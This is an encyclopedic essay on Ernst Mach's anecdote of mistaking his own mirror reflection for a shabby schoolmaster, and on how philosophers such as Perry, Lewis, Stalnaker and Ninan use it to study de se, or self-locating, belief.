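# Mach's "shabby pedagogue" and belief about oneself

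## What happened on the omnibus, and what did Mach say it showed?

Mach's "shabby pedagogue" is an example in the philosophy of mind and language, taken from a story that the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach (1838–1916) told about his own mistake. He climbed into an omnibus, saw a man get in at the other end, took him for a shabby schoolteacher, and then noticed that he was looking into a mirror. Philosophers use the story to distinguish a belief about someone who happens to be oneself from a belief about oneself as oneself, the kind one would express with the word "I". When he first saw the man, Mach had a low opinion of someone who was in fact Mach, but he would not yet have expressed that opinion using "I".

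Mach told the omnibus story in his work on the senses, to make a point about how badly people know their own looks. Most people know his name from the Mach number, which compares a speed with the speed of sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach*, the young Einstein also credited him as the philosophical forerunner of relativity theory. Philosophers have since asked what a person learns at a moment like the one on the omnibus, and why learning it changes what the person does. Some have gone on to ask how to assign probabilities to who and where one is.

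### The footnote

Mach (1900) tells the omnibus story in a footnote to the opening chapter of *Die Analyse der Empfindungen und das Verhältniss des Physischen zum Psychischen*, after a similar one. In the earlier story, he was a young man and saw a face in profile in the street that he found thoroughly unpleasant, even repulsive. He got quite a fright when he recognised it as his own. He was walking past a shop that sold mirrors, and two mirrors set at an angle to each other had shown him his face from the side.

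Mach's omnibus ride was recent when he wrote about it. He was very tired after a hard night on the railway, and as he got in, he saw a man getting in from the other side. "Was steigt doch da für ein herabgekommener Schulmeister ein", he thought (roughly, "what a run-down schoolmaster is getting in there"). The man was Mach himself, reflected in a large mirror opposite him.

*Herabgekommen* literally means "come down" and describes someone who has seen better days. In the 1897 translation, *Contributions to the Analysis of the Sensations*, Mach sees a "degenerate pedagogue". C. M. Williams translated most of that book, but T. J. McCormack translated the introductory chapter, so the phrase is probably his. In Sydney Waterlow's revised and enlarged translation, *The Analysis of Sensations* (Mach, 1914), Mach thinks, "What a shabby pedagogue that is, that has just entered". Waterlow's phrase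 became the usual one, and it is better, since "degenerate" suggests bad morals, while the German suggests bad luck and worn clothes. Mach read all of Waterlow's translation in manuscript, so he presumably had no objection to the phrase.

Mach wrote that the ride happened "not long ago" and left those words unchanged from one edition to the next, so a reader of the 1914 translation would date it decades too late. The book first came out in 1886 under a different title, *Beiträge zur Analyse der Empfindungen*, with a preface that Mach signed in Prague in November 1885. Both mirror stories were in print in English by 1890, when the American journal *The Monist* published Mach's article *The Analysis of the Sensations*, so the ride cannot have been later than that. In the 1897 translation, Mach added a bracketed remark, dated 1895, about a book by the French psychologist Théodule Ribot that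 he had not known when he wrote "these lines". The 1900 edition dates those lines to 1886. The stories therefore very probably go back to the first edition, and the ride to about 1885, when Mach was a professor in Prague.

### What Mach wanted it to show

In his opening chapter, "Antimetaphysical", Mach starts from colours, sounds, pressures and the like, and asks how people come to pick out lasting things among them. Some bundles of these elements are more stable than others, and people name the stable ones. Mach's writing table may get an ink stain or a new leg, but for him it is still the table at which he writes every day. In his view, the "I", or ego, is another such bundle, made of memories, moods and feelings joined to one particular body. Like the table, it is only relatively permanent.

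Mach argues that the self seems absolutely permanent mostly because it changes slowly. Yesterday's plans carry over into today, and small habits persist unnoticed. Yet over a lifetime the changes are large. Mach says that he would take the boy he once was for a different person if the chain of memories did not connect them, and that articles he had written twenty years earlier struck him as foreign.

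Mach then turns to the body. It too changes slowly, but he thinks this helps hold the ego together much less than people imagine, because they notice and analyse their bodies far less than their minds and characters. "Personally, people know themselves very poorly", he writes in the 1914 translation, and he attaches the footnote to that sentence. If a man can look straight at his own figure and take it for a stranger's, familiarity with that figure can hardly be what gives him his sense of being the same person from day to day.

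The stories are thin evidence for the general claim that people know themselves poorly. They show only that a person can fail to recognise himself. The two angled mirrors gave Mach a side view that an ordinary mirror does not give, and on the omnibus he was exhausted. The stories also concern only how a body looks. Ribot had stressed the part that general bodily feeling plays in making up the ego, and Mach says that he can only agree. The two views are compatible if we distinguish the felt body from the seen one, since a tired man can feel his own aching back even when he doesn't recognise his reflection.

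Mach's account of how he sees his own body, in the same chapter, helps to explain the mistake. He describes and draws what he sees when he lies on a sofa with his right eye shut. The ridge of his eyebrow, his nose and his moustache frame part of a body with no head. He lists this partial, headless view among the things that distinguish his own body from everyone else's. By that standard, a complete man with a face, coming in at the far door, looks like somebody else.

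The footnote ends with a dry remark: "Der Classenhabitus war mir also viel geläufiger, als mein Specialhabitus". *Habitus* here means a person's outward bearing, but it can also suggest clothing, and in 1890 the translator of *The Analysis of the Sensations* mistranslated it, making Mach conclude that he knew his ordinary dress better than his travelling clothes. The later English versions corrected this: "The physiognomy of my class, accordingly, was better known to me than my own." By his "class" Mach seems to mean men who taught for a living. He had looked at such men across tables and lecture rooms for years and could recognise one at a glance, even when half asleep, but he did not recognise himself. His judgement of the man was otherwise mostly right, since the man did teach and may well have looked run-down after a night on the train, but Mach took him for another passenger.

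Mach drew no conclusion from this about the word "I". He went on to argue that the ego has no sharp boundary. It can spread, as when a virtuoso commands an instrument almost as well as his own body, and in depression it shrinks until a wall seems to cut it off from the world. He called "body" and "ego" *Nothbehelfe*, or makeshifts, that help people get their bearings and serve practical ends such as taking hold of things and avoiding pain. He thought investigators had to give them up for many scientific purposes. Mach treated concepts generally in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his philosophy of science as stressing their provisional and economical character.

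Mach came closest to the later debate when he endorsed a remark by Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, the eighteenth-century physicist and aphorist. Lichtenberg held that one ought to say "it thinks", as one says "it lightens", and that assuming an "I" is merely a practical necessity. This is a doubt about whether "I" names any single lasting thing. Philosophers now use the omnibus story to ask a different question, namely what a man comes to believe when he goes from thinking "he" to thinking "I". Someone who has no doubt that persons exist can still ask that.

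### From Freud to Perry

Freud (1919) retells both episodes in a footnote to *Das Unheimliche* ("The Uncanny"), citing Mach's 1900 edition, and adds one of his own. He was alone in a sleeping compartment when a jolt of the train swung open the washroom door, and an elderly gentleman in a dressing gown and travelling cap came in. Freud assumed the man had lost his way and got up to redirect him, then saw that the intruder was his own reflection in the mirror on the door. He remembered disliking the man's appearance.

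Freud was writing about the figure of the double, and the dislike interested him. He observes that neither he nor Mach was frightened by a double, since neither had recognised one. He wonders whether their distaste was a remnant of an older dread. Freud omits Mach's closing remark about his own class, and with it the claim about self-knowledge that Mach told the story to support.

John Perry, an American philosopher who has written about self-knowledge since the 1970s, did the most to make the example known in philosophy. The debate he used it in was already under way by the 1960s, when Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that self-knowledge cannot be translated into other terms. Much later work builds on two papers from 1979, which use other characters. Perry's "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" has a shopper with a leaking bag of sugar, and David Lewis's "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*"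 has a pair of all-knowing gods. Mach's omnibus is central to *The Self* (Perry 1998), an encyclopedia article that Perry had finished by June 1995. It draws on "Self-Notions", a 1990 paper in which he worked out his account of the special idea that each person has of himself or herself. Some discussions of the topic omit the story, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 entry on self-locating beliefs.

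Perry tells it rather differently from Mach. The night train has gone, and so has the tiredness. The man at the far end is now "scruffy" and "bookish", and the mirror has acquired a purpose: it is the kind that conductors used for keeping an eye on the passengers. Mach mentions no conductor, only a large mirror. These changes are harmless. The more important one is that Perry writes out a train of thought in three steps:

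1. That man is a shabby pedagogue.
2. I am that man.
3. I am a shabby pedagogue.

Mach's own text contains something close to the opening step, although his German has no "that man", only *da*, "there", which picks out the newcomer by where he is. For the middle step Mach has "It was myself". Perry added the last step. Mach never says that he went on to think himself shabby, and he might just as well have dropped the judgement once he knew whom it concerned. People often revise a harsh opinion when they find out that it applies to them. Perry needs the last step because his subject is self-knowledge. He points out that at the beginning Mach already knew something about a person who was in fact Mach, yet nobody would call this self-knowledge until Mach could say "I". The argument still works if Mach was not really shabby, and so did not know that he was, because it can be made about belief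 alone, as it is by most later writers.

### Three kinds of belief

Philosophers have Latin names for the differences in play, and Mach's thoughts, with Perry's last step supplied, illustrate them well.

A *de dicto* belief ("of what is said") is a belief that a proposition is true. Suppose Mach had believed only that some schoolmaster on the omnibus was shabby. Any shabby schoolmaster on board would have made that belief true, whether or not Mach had seen him.

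A *de re* belief ("of the thing") is a belief about a particular thing or person. Mach believed of the man he saw that he was shabby, and this belief is true only if that man was shabby. If Mach had been neat and a shabby schoolmaster had been sitting unseen in the corner, the *de dicto* belief would have been true and the *de re* belief false.

A *de se* belief ("of oneself") is a belief about oneself as oneself, which one would express with "I". Mach had such a belief when he recognised himself, and he would have had another if he had then thought "I am shabby". Many writers instead use the term "self-locating belief", which covers beliefs about who one is, where one is or what time it is. The wider term is useful because "here" and "now" behave much as "I" does. In an example from Perry, someone knows that a party is on the fourth of July but stays at home because he does not realise that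 today is the fourth.

The omnibus story shows that a *de se* belief is more than a *de re* belief in which the believer and the person believed about are the same. Mach met that condition the moment he looked up, because the man he saw was Mach, and so he had a *de re* belief about Mach. But if a fellow passenger had asked him at that moment whether he was thinking about himself, he would sincerely have said no.

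## What did Mach not know before he recognised himself?

When Mach recognised himself, he seems to have learned something that he could have put as "I am a shabby pedagogue". Perry and Lewis both argued that a person can believe every relevant proposition and still be ignorant of this sort of thing. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), call this the argument from ignorance. Applied to Mach, and granting that he really was shabby, it goes like this:

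1. Before he recognised himself, Mach lacked the belief that he would have expressed as "I am a shabby pedagogue", and lacking it was a kind of ignorance.
2. Mach already believed every true proposition that could have removed this ignorance.
3. So what he lacked was something other than belief in a proposition.

Here, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways the world could be, and it has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. Few people would deny premise 1, and the conclusion follows from the two premises, so most of the dispute is about premise 2.

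### Replacing "I"

We can defend premise 2 by replacing "I" with another expression that picks out Mach and asking whether he could believe the resulting sentence without recognising himself.

*That man is a shabby pedagogue.* Mach believed this from the moment he looked up.

Mach could have believed that Mach was a shabby pedagogue without realising that he himself was one. Suppose that he was so exhausted that he had forgotten his own name, and a passenger nodded towards the mirror and whispered, "That's Mach, the shabby pedagogue." Mach would believe her and still think that she was talking about a stranger. Perry invented an amnesiac with the same problem, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of Lingens without knowing that it is about him. The real Mach knew his name, so he would have recognised himself as soon as he heard the whisper, but only because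 he also believed "I am Mach". The explanation therefore still depends on a belief that he would express with "I".

Suppose Mach is the most tired passenger on the omnibus. He could believe that the most tired passenger is a shabby pedagogue without believing that he himself is one, because he might think the man he sees opposite is more tired than he is. The same can happen with other descriptions that fit Mach, as long as he doesn't realise that they fit him.

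These replacements cover more cases than they seem to. Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* sets out Neil Feit's version of the argument, on which anything Mach learned would have to be a proposition either directly about a particular man or about whoever fits some description. Mach already believed the direct proposition, because he believed it of the man he saw. As for descriptions, if Mach suspects that the universe contains an exact duplicate of his surroundings, including the omnibus, he will not believe that any purely qualitative description fits just one man, but he can still come to think himself shabby.

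Followers of Frege such as Gareth Evans and John McDowell, whom Ninan mentions here, could still hold that Mach learned a proposition when he recognised himself. They could say that there are several propositions directly about Mach, and that he can grasp one of them only by thinking of himself as "I". Propositions of this kind are distinguished more finely than sets of possible worlds.

### Two men in an overhead mirror

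The substitutions show that Mach could have believed each of these things without recognising himself. But they don't rule out that he was missing some other ordinary fact, and in the story as he told it he was missing an obvious one, because he thought a second man had got in at the other side when there was only a mirror. When he recognised himself, he corrected that mistake, and someone who thinks all belief is belief in propositions can say that this was what he learned. The omnibus story therefore doesn't satisfy premise 2.

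Suppose, in a cleaner version of the case, that two men board an omnibus at the same moment, one shabby and one smart, and that Mach is one of them. An overhead mirror shows him both. He knows that it is a mirror, that exactly two men boarded, that he is one of them, and what each is wearing, but he is too tired to work out which one he is. When he realises that he is the shabby one, he doesn't have to change his mind about how many men there are or what they look like.

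Even so, Mach could work out which man he is from an ordinary fact. He can describe himself as "the man now thinking this", or, to avoid "now" and "this", as the man who at five past eight is wondering which of the two he is. If the smart man is thinking about his dinner instead, then Mach doesn't know an ordinary fact about the omnibus, that the shabby man is the one wondering which he is. Once he learns that, he knows which man he is. Egan and Titelbaum point out that most realistic cases have the same problem, because people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves.

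Lewis (1979) answers this in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He allows that Lingens might learn who and where he is by reading that exactly one person in the world is having such-and-such perceptions, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, on the sixth floor. But the book helps only because Lingens already believes that he himself is having those perceptions, and he didn't get that belief from a book. In the same way, Mach has to believe "I am the one who is wondering". I think Lewis is right about this, but as Egan and Titelbaum observe, the reply weakens the argument. We wanted a case in which someone plainly lacks no proposition, but we have a theory about why the missing proposition would help.

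### The two gods

Lewis therefore imagined a harder case, in which two gods know exactly which possible world they live in and so know every proposition that is true there. The god on the tallest mountain scatters manna and the god on the coldest mountain hurls thunderbolts, but neither knows which one he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before but no more propositions, because he already knew all the true ones.

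Here premise 2 is true by stipulation, but the case is very odd, and it has to be odder than it first looks. The two gods must have matching thoughts and experiences, because if the manna god had a thought that the other lacked, he could notice himself having it and, knowing which god has that thought, find out where he lives. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. Egan and Titelbaum find it natural to worry about choosing a theory of belief based on intuitions about such creatures.

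### Believing as ascribing a property to oneself

Lewis concluded that the objects of belief are properties, and that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes "I am shabby" ascribes to himself the property of being shabby. If the manna god found out who he was, he would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain.

This also covers beliefs that don't seem to be about oneself. Every proposition corresponds to the property of living in a world where that proposition is true. When Mach believes that omnibuses have mirrors, he ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where omnibuses have mirrors. Either everyone in a world has such a property or nobody does. Being shabby corresponds to no proposition, because some people in a world are shabby and others aren't. *De dicto* belief is then the special case of *de se* belief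 in which people locate themselves among the possible worlds but not within one.

Philosophers often state the same account using centred worlds. A centred world is a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩ of a world, a time and an individual, and it represents a position that a believer might occupy. The property of being shabby corresponds to the set of triples in which i is shabby at t in w. A proposition corresponds to the set of triples in which the proposition is true in w, whatever t and i are.

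The idea of centring comes from W. V. Quine, who used it for a cat that wants to be on a roof, out of reach of a dog. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on its roof while another is in the dog's jaws, so the cat's wish must concern its own place in the world as well as what the world is like. Lewis uses pairs of a world and an inhabitant. He can leave out the time because he sometimes treats the believer as a momentary slice of a person. An insomniac may know everything about the night except whether it is now 3:49, and on Lewis's view the slice of him at 3:49 fails to locate itself in time.

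Under the overhead mirror, suppose that Mach is sure about everything except which man he is. Before he recognises himself, two centred worlds are compatible with what he believes:

{⟨w, t, the shabby man⟩, ⟨w, t, the smart man⟩}

Afterwards there is one:

{⟨w, t, the shabby man⟩}

The world w is the same throughout, but on the real omnibus the worlds compatible with Mach's beliefs changed too. Before he recognised himself, every triple compatible with his beliefs had a world in which two men got in and an individual who was looking at the other man. Afterwards, the worlds had one man and a mirror.

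On Lewis's account, seeing someone is one of the relations that let a person have *de re* beliefs about them. At the start, Mach ascribed to himself the property of seeing a shabby man. The man he saw was Mach, so he believed of Mach that he was shabby, but he did not yet ascribe shabbiness to himself. Lewis ends his paper with a very similar example from David Kaplan, in which a man watches himself in reflecting glass and thinks that the trousers of the person he is watching are on fire.

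Lewis's account needs more than the switch from propositions to properties. When Mach looked up, he already ascribed shabbiness to someone who was in fact Mach. To recognise himself, he has to ascribe it to himself in the special way that makes it an "I" belief. Lewis explains this kind of ascription mainly through examples and the role that belief plays in a person's psychology.

### What Heimson shares with Hume

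Lewis found further support in another of Perry's characters, a madman called Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume rightly believed the same of himself. Lewis supposes that Heimson's head matches Hume's in everything relevant to what they believe, so in an important sense they believe the same thing. What they both believe can be a property, being Hume, which each man ascribes to himself but only Hume has. It cannot be a proposition, because the two men belong to one world and a proposition would be true for both or false for both. Likewise, if both men under the overhead mirror thought "I am the shabby one", they would share a belief that was true for Mach and false for his neighbour.

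Lewis thought that this also solved a different problem. Heimson could not have been Hume, so the proposition that Heimson is Hume is the empty set of possible worlds, which is surely not what Heimson believes. But Ninan points out that Heimson's loyal wife might believe that her husband is Hume. Her belief raises the same problem for treating propositions as sets of possible worlds, even though it isn't about herself.

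The argument from shared belief is better, though it rests on the disputed assumption that what people believe depends only on what is in their heads. Many philosophers reject this because of Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Oscar on Earth and his double there both say "Water contains hydrogen", and only Oscar is right. If Lewis's assumption is correct, the two presumably believe the same thing, so their belief would again be true for one and false for the other, even though neither said "I". Lewis could reply that beliefs about water are beliefs about "the liquid in the lakes on my planet". Someone who thinks that a person's surroundings help determine what they believe can deny that Heimson and Hume believe the same thing.

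### Stalnaker's objection

Robert Stalnaker denied that there could be gods like Lewis's. Defending the possible-worlds account in 1981, he argued that a god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which world he is in, because he hasn't ruled out another world in which the two gods have changed places. So there is a true proposition that the god doesn't know, and he is not all-knowing.

Lewis had considered a reply of this kind. He calls the gods' actual world W, and V is a world exactly like it except that the gods have traded places. Lewis supposes that the god on the tallest mountain knows he is in W and not V. W still has two mountains, and for all the god knows, he lives on the other one. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", because he knows every true proposition. But if he were the other god, the same words would express a different,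 false proposition. Since he doesn't know which god he is, he doesn't know which of the two propositions his words express.

This works only if a god can rule out V and still wonder where he lives. Stalnaker holds that such a god would have nothing left to wonder about. I don't think the example can decide between the two philosophers, since each describes it in the terms of his own theory. Stalnaker's view requires W and V to be different worlds even though they differ only in which god is which, and many philosophers doubt that two worlds can differ in that alone. According to Egan and Titelbaum, Stalnaker later conceded that his approach needs haecceities, which are properties of being this very individual, beyond everything one could say about what an individual is like.

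His view handles the case of the overhead mirror more easily. Mach might have owned a better coat, so there is nothing strange about a world in which he is the smartly dressed man, and we can say that he hasn't ruled it out.

### Is Mach like someone who has not heard about Clark Kent?

Other critics think there was never anything special about "I" in these cases. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2013) describe a supermarket shopper who is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, but keeps walking past Superman. Eventually the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent. Like Mach, the shopper didn't know who someone was and then found out, but that person was someone else.

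Philosophers call such cases Frege puzzles. A rational person can believe that Hesperus, the evening star, is a planet without believing that Phosphorus, the morning star, is one, although both are Venus. Every theory of belief has to deal with these puzzles, and Cappelen and Dever think that whatever deals with them will also deal with Mach, who failed to see that "that man" and "I" referred to the same person. Michael Devitt calls the idea that first-person thoughts are particularly problematic a myth. Magidor also speaks of a myth, and mainly disputes Lewis's claim that such beliefs force us to replace possible worlds with centred ones. Morgan (2023) compares first-person beliefs, as the critics see them, to mammals native to Wyoming or France, which have important things in common, but only the things that all mammals have in common.

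The objection seriously weakens the substitution argument. Ninan runs the same argument on a shopper who discovers that Superman is making a mess. She already believed this of the man who is Superman, because she believed it of Clark Kent. If she suspects that the universe contains a duplicate region, no purely qualitative description will capture what she learned either. So if the argument proves that Mach learned no proposition, it proves the same about her. Cappelen and Dever treat the case of the gods as another Frege puzzle, in which the manna god knows that the manna god lives on the tallest mountain, but not that he himself lives there. Ninan adds that the case may show only that propositions are not sets of worlds, which followers of Frege already believed.

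Egan and Titelbaum concede that the theory of propositions may need no special change to handle "I". Suppose, as in one solution to Frege's puzzle, that people believe propositions under guises, so that the shopper believes one proposition under a Superman guise and a Clark Kent guise. When Mach recognises himself, he believes the proposition under a different kind of guise, not just another description or another "that man", and this is enough to make self-locating beliefs a distinctive class. James Shaw concedes less than they do, and argues from cases of pure *de se* ignorance, which he thinks the comparison with Frege puzzles doesn't affect.

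Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, also think that there are pure cases. Their test is whether objective information alone can clear up the puzzle, as it can for a Frege puzzle but not for a *de se* one. We can enlighten the shopper just by telling her that Superman is Clark Kent. No such sentence would enlighten Mach under the overhead mirror. "The shabby man is Mach" helps him only if he knows that he is Mach, and "the shabby man is the one who is wondering" helps him only if he knows that he is wondering. This seems to me the best reply about ignorance. Lewis made the same point with Lingens and his books, but the contrast with Superman makes it more convincing.

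Ninan accepts most of what the critics say about the famous cases but argues differently. Philosophers usually want the content of a belief to help explain both agreement and action. People agree when they believe the same content, and people whose beliefs and desires have the same contents should, other things being equal, act alike. Suppose (the example is mine) that a passenger and Mach both believe that Mach's collar is sticking up, and both want it flat. They agree, so their beliefs and desires should have the same contents, and both should reach for their own collars, but only Mach does. The Superman case doesn't raise this problem, because two people who agree that Superman is making a mess, and who want the same things, can be expected to do much the same about it. If Ninan is right, no single content can explain both agreement and action when the belief is about oneself.

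### Propositions or properties?

*The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017) describes the remaining choice as which of two traditional assumptions about belief to give up: that different people can share the contents of their beliefs, or that those contents are true or false for everyone alike. Lewis gave up the second. Frege gave up the first, holding that each person is presented to himself in a way he is presented to nobody else.

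Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that Lewis chose wrongly, because his account makes it hard to see how people agree. If beliefs are about propositions, two people agree when they believe the same one. If beliefs are about properties, believing the same one is not enough, or Heimson would agree with Hume. Suppose Lingens knows who he is but doesn't know whether he is talking to Lauben or Harold, and the speaker, who is in fact Lauben, says "I am tired". To agree with Lauben, Lingens would have to ascribe to himself a property that he has in exactly the possible worlds where Lauben is tired. To agree with Harold, he would need one that he has in exactly the worlds where Harold is tired. No property meets both conditions, so Lingens can't know of any property that believing it would mean agreeing with the speaker, even though it seems easy to tell someone that you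 are tired.

A defender of Lewis might answer that Lingens need only believe that the person talking to him is tired. Caie and Ninan's condition rules this out, because in some worlds Lauben is tired and says nothing. But it isn't obvious that everyday agreement requires a match across all possible worlds. Propositions don't completely remove the difficulty either. Lingens knows that he would agree with the speaker by believing the same proposition, but if that proposition is about Lauben, he may not know which one it is.

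Caie and Ninan develop two accounts on which first-person beliefs are beliefs in propositions. On the simpler one, Mach believes that he himself is shabby just if he believes the proposition that Mach is shabby. Mach could then never fail to know that he was Mach, because the proposition that Mach is Mach is a necessary truth, and they count all necessary truths as a single proposition that everyone believes. The account also fits the omnibus case badly. If Mach believed that Mach was shabby as soon as he saw the man in the mirror, the account implies that he already believed that he himself was shabby. A defender would have to say that he believed only something weaker, for example that the man he saw was shabby.

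They prefer an account that adds propositions about who one is, which even all the ordinary facts about a world don't settle. On this account, when Heimson and Hume each think that he is Hume, they believe incompatible propositions, and only Hume's is true. The gods know every ordinary proposition but not all of the additional ones. So Stalnaker is right that there is a truth they don't know, and Lewis is right that a complete description of their world in ordinary propositions would not tell them what it is.

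Caie and Ninan accept a point that Stalnaker makes with an example of two men in a house. Albert is in the kitchen and Boris is in the basement. Each knows where both of them are, so they can believe all the same propositions, yet only Albert takes himself to be in the kitchen. Caie and Ninan therefore keep Lewis's idea that people ascribe properties to themselves, but they explain these ascriptions by the propositions a person believes together with further facts, such as who that person is.

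## Why does recognising oneself change what one does?

Two people can agree about where each of them is and still do different things. In *In Defense of De Se Content*, Torre (2018) gives the example of Albert, who loads the dishwasher in the kitchen, and Boris, who unloads the washing machine in the basement. Similarly, Mach and a fellow passenger may agree that Mach is shabby, but only Mach will straighten his coat, and only once he has recognised himself.

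Mach does not say that he did anything once he recognised himself, and after a night on the train he may not have bothered to tidy himself up. Philosophers who argue from action therefore use cases in which someone clearly acts.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other. Some shopper's sack had evidently torn, and Perry wanted to warn him. The trail grew thicker with each trip. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but the belief that seems to explain why he stopped was a new one, "I am making a mess".

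Perry then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter, which brings the story closer to Mach's. He sees a man with a leaking sack, doesn't realise he is looking at himself, and says truly, "He is making a mess." He now has a *de re* belief about John Perry, but instead of stopping, he speeds up to catch the man.

In Kaplan's example, a man sees his own burning trousers in a mirror. McKay (1986), in *His Burning Pants*, says that the man would shout "Drop and roll!" while he thought the trousers were someone else's. Once he realised they were his own, he would panic, or drop and roll himself.

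Replacing "I" with a name works no better here than it did for Mach. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain why Perry stopped only because we assume he knew that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was General de Gaulle, and had come to believe that de Gaulle was making a mess, he would also have stopped.

### One proposition, two belief states

Perry responds by distinguishing what a person believes from the belief state, the inner condition by which he believes it. When Mach looks up, he believes a proposition directly about Mach, that he is shabby. He believes it by being in a state that would lead him to say "He is shabby". When he recognises himself, he can go on believing the same proposition, but he now also believes it by being in a state that would lead him to say "I am shabby". This new state, together with a wish to look respectable, explains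 why he reaches for his coat.

Which proposition someone believes depends on their belief state, but also on who they are and when they are in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect each to look in their own cart, though there is no one person they all believe is making a mess. Conversely, anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

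Belief states also have to change as time passes. Someone with a meeting at noon goes from "It will begin" to "It is beginning" to "It has begun", and prepares, sets off or apologises to match. Throughout, he believes of noon that the meeting starts then. Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, woke up in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in, and so believed falsely that he was a young man.

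Perry can therefore say that Mach and the passenger agree because they believe the same proposition, but act differently because they are in different belief states.

Lewis explains the shoppers' behaviour by what they believe, since on his account each ascribes to himself the property of making a mess. Perry keeps ordinary propositions as the things people believe, and explains the behaviour by how they believe them. Torre thinks this is largely a difference in terminology. We could label Perry's belief states with Lewis's properties, and the states do what philosophers usually expect the content of a belief to do. They account for what the shoppers have in common and can represent someone's situation well or badly, as when a man whose trousers are on fire thinks "His trousers are on fire" instead of "My trousers are on fire". Lewis read Perry as giving each belief two contents. Lewis and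 Perry still disagree about which of these to call the thing believed, and so about whether Mach, thinking "I am shabby", believes the same thing as a passenger who thinks "He is shabby" about him.

### Lint on the waistcoat

We have picked out the important belief state by what a person in it would say, but we haven't explained why someone in that state reaches for his own coat. In his encyclopedia article on the self, Perry answers this by extending Mach's story. Suppose that Mach, still confused, wants to know whether the shabby pedagogue has lint on his waistcoat. He has to walk over and look. If he wants to know whether he himself has lint on his, he only has to lower his head. If he finds some, he can remove it by quickly brushing a hand across his front, which works only on his own waistcoat.

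Perry calls some ways of finding something out "normally self-informative", such as feeling hungry or lowering one's head to look. He calls some ways of acting "normally self-effecting", such as lifting a cup to one's lips or brushing one's own front. The word "normally" allows for freak cases. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) imagines a mad scientist at the cinema who crosses two people's nerves, so that the more one eats, the fuller the other feels.

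For Perry, a notion is an idea of a particular thing, with a file of information about that thing. A person's self-notion is the one that collects in its file what he learns in self-informative ways, and that guides his self-effecting actions. Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, points out that this definition isn't circular, because we can identify these ways of knowing and acting without mentioning the self-notion. Self-informative ways of knowing normally give information about the person using them, and self-effecting actions normally affect the person doing them.

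Van Leeuwen illustrates the definition with Jean Valjean, the convict in *Les Misérables*, who hears that prisoner 24601 is going into solitary confinement and thinks that 24601 is unfortunate, having forgotten that the number is his own. His notion of 24601 is a notion of himself, but it isn't his self-notion. When he has a toothache, he doesn't come to believe that 24601 has one, and wanting 24601 to be well fed doesn't lead him to eat.

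We can describe Mach in the same way. When he sees the man, he opens a temporary file on him and puts "shabby" and "schoolmaster" in it. The file for his self-notion already contains "tired" and "just off the night train". When he recognises himself, he connects the two files, and he can now act on "shabby" by brushing his own coat. Information also flows the other way, so he now knows that the man in the mirror has had a hard night.

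A person can keep adding information to their self-notion for a lifetime, but they can't do this with "here". If Perry thinks in Tokyo that Japanese is the official language here, and thinks in Palo Alto that Senator Stanford used to live near here, he shouldn't combine the two thoughts, because they are about different places. But he can safely combine everything he has learned about himself as "I", because he will never be anyone else.

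People can act while knowing very little about who they are. In his 2023 paper, Perry describes an amnesiac soldier in hospital who can't find himself on a list of names. When a nurse brings food, he still knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put the food in. Perry calls this primitive self-knowledge and thinks that even snails have it. Far fewer animals can combine it with information that they would normally get about others, such as what they see in a mirror. He suggests that an animal needs this ability to pass the mirror test, in which it has to use its reflection to find a mark on its own body. On this account, Mach briefly failed to combine the two kinds of information when he saw his own reflection.

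### Headaches and mirrors

Perry says that if Mach had lowered his head and found lint, he would have had no doubt about whom it was on. Philosophers following Sydney Shoemaker describe such judgments as immune to error through misidentification. A judgment "I am F" has this immunity if the person's grounds for it rule out his being right that someone is F but wrong about who it is.

Suppose Mach judges "I have a headache" because he feels one. He can't sensibly wonder whether the man opposite has it instead. He didn't notice that someone had a headache and then work out that it was him. If he has forgotten his name, he may not know whether the sufferer is Mach or Freud, but he still knows that it is "I" and not "you" or "that man". He can still be wrong about what is happening to him. Van Leeuwen mentions someone who feels flushed and wrongly thinks he is blushing, but can't be wrong about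 who feels flushed.

The judgment "I am shabby", when made from a mirror, rests on the belief "I am that man", which could be false. Suppose the large mirror had really been a window, with a shabby schoolmaster boarding on the other side, and Mach, who had been fooled by mirrors before, took the man for his reflection. He would be right that someone was shabby but wrong about who. On the real omnibus he made the opposite mistake and took himself for someone else.

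The immunity depends on how someone makes the judgement, not on the words used. If Mach saw the man in the mirror clutch his forehead and concluded that he himself had a headache, his judgement would not be immune. Looking down and seeing lint is less secure than feeling a headache, since on a crowded omnibus a man might mistake his neighbour's sleeve for his own. But Mach can normally act on either kind of information without first working out whom it concerns. Van Leeuwen argues that this is why such ways of knowing can be the basis for a self-notion.

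### Is the difference only in what one can do?

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that people need "I" beliefs to act. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. Most philosophers would say he must believe "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if François ducks. A bystander could believe and want all this without ducking, because only François can perform the action of François ducking. Likewise, the passenger can't straighten Mach's coat in the way Mach can.

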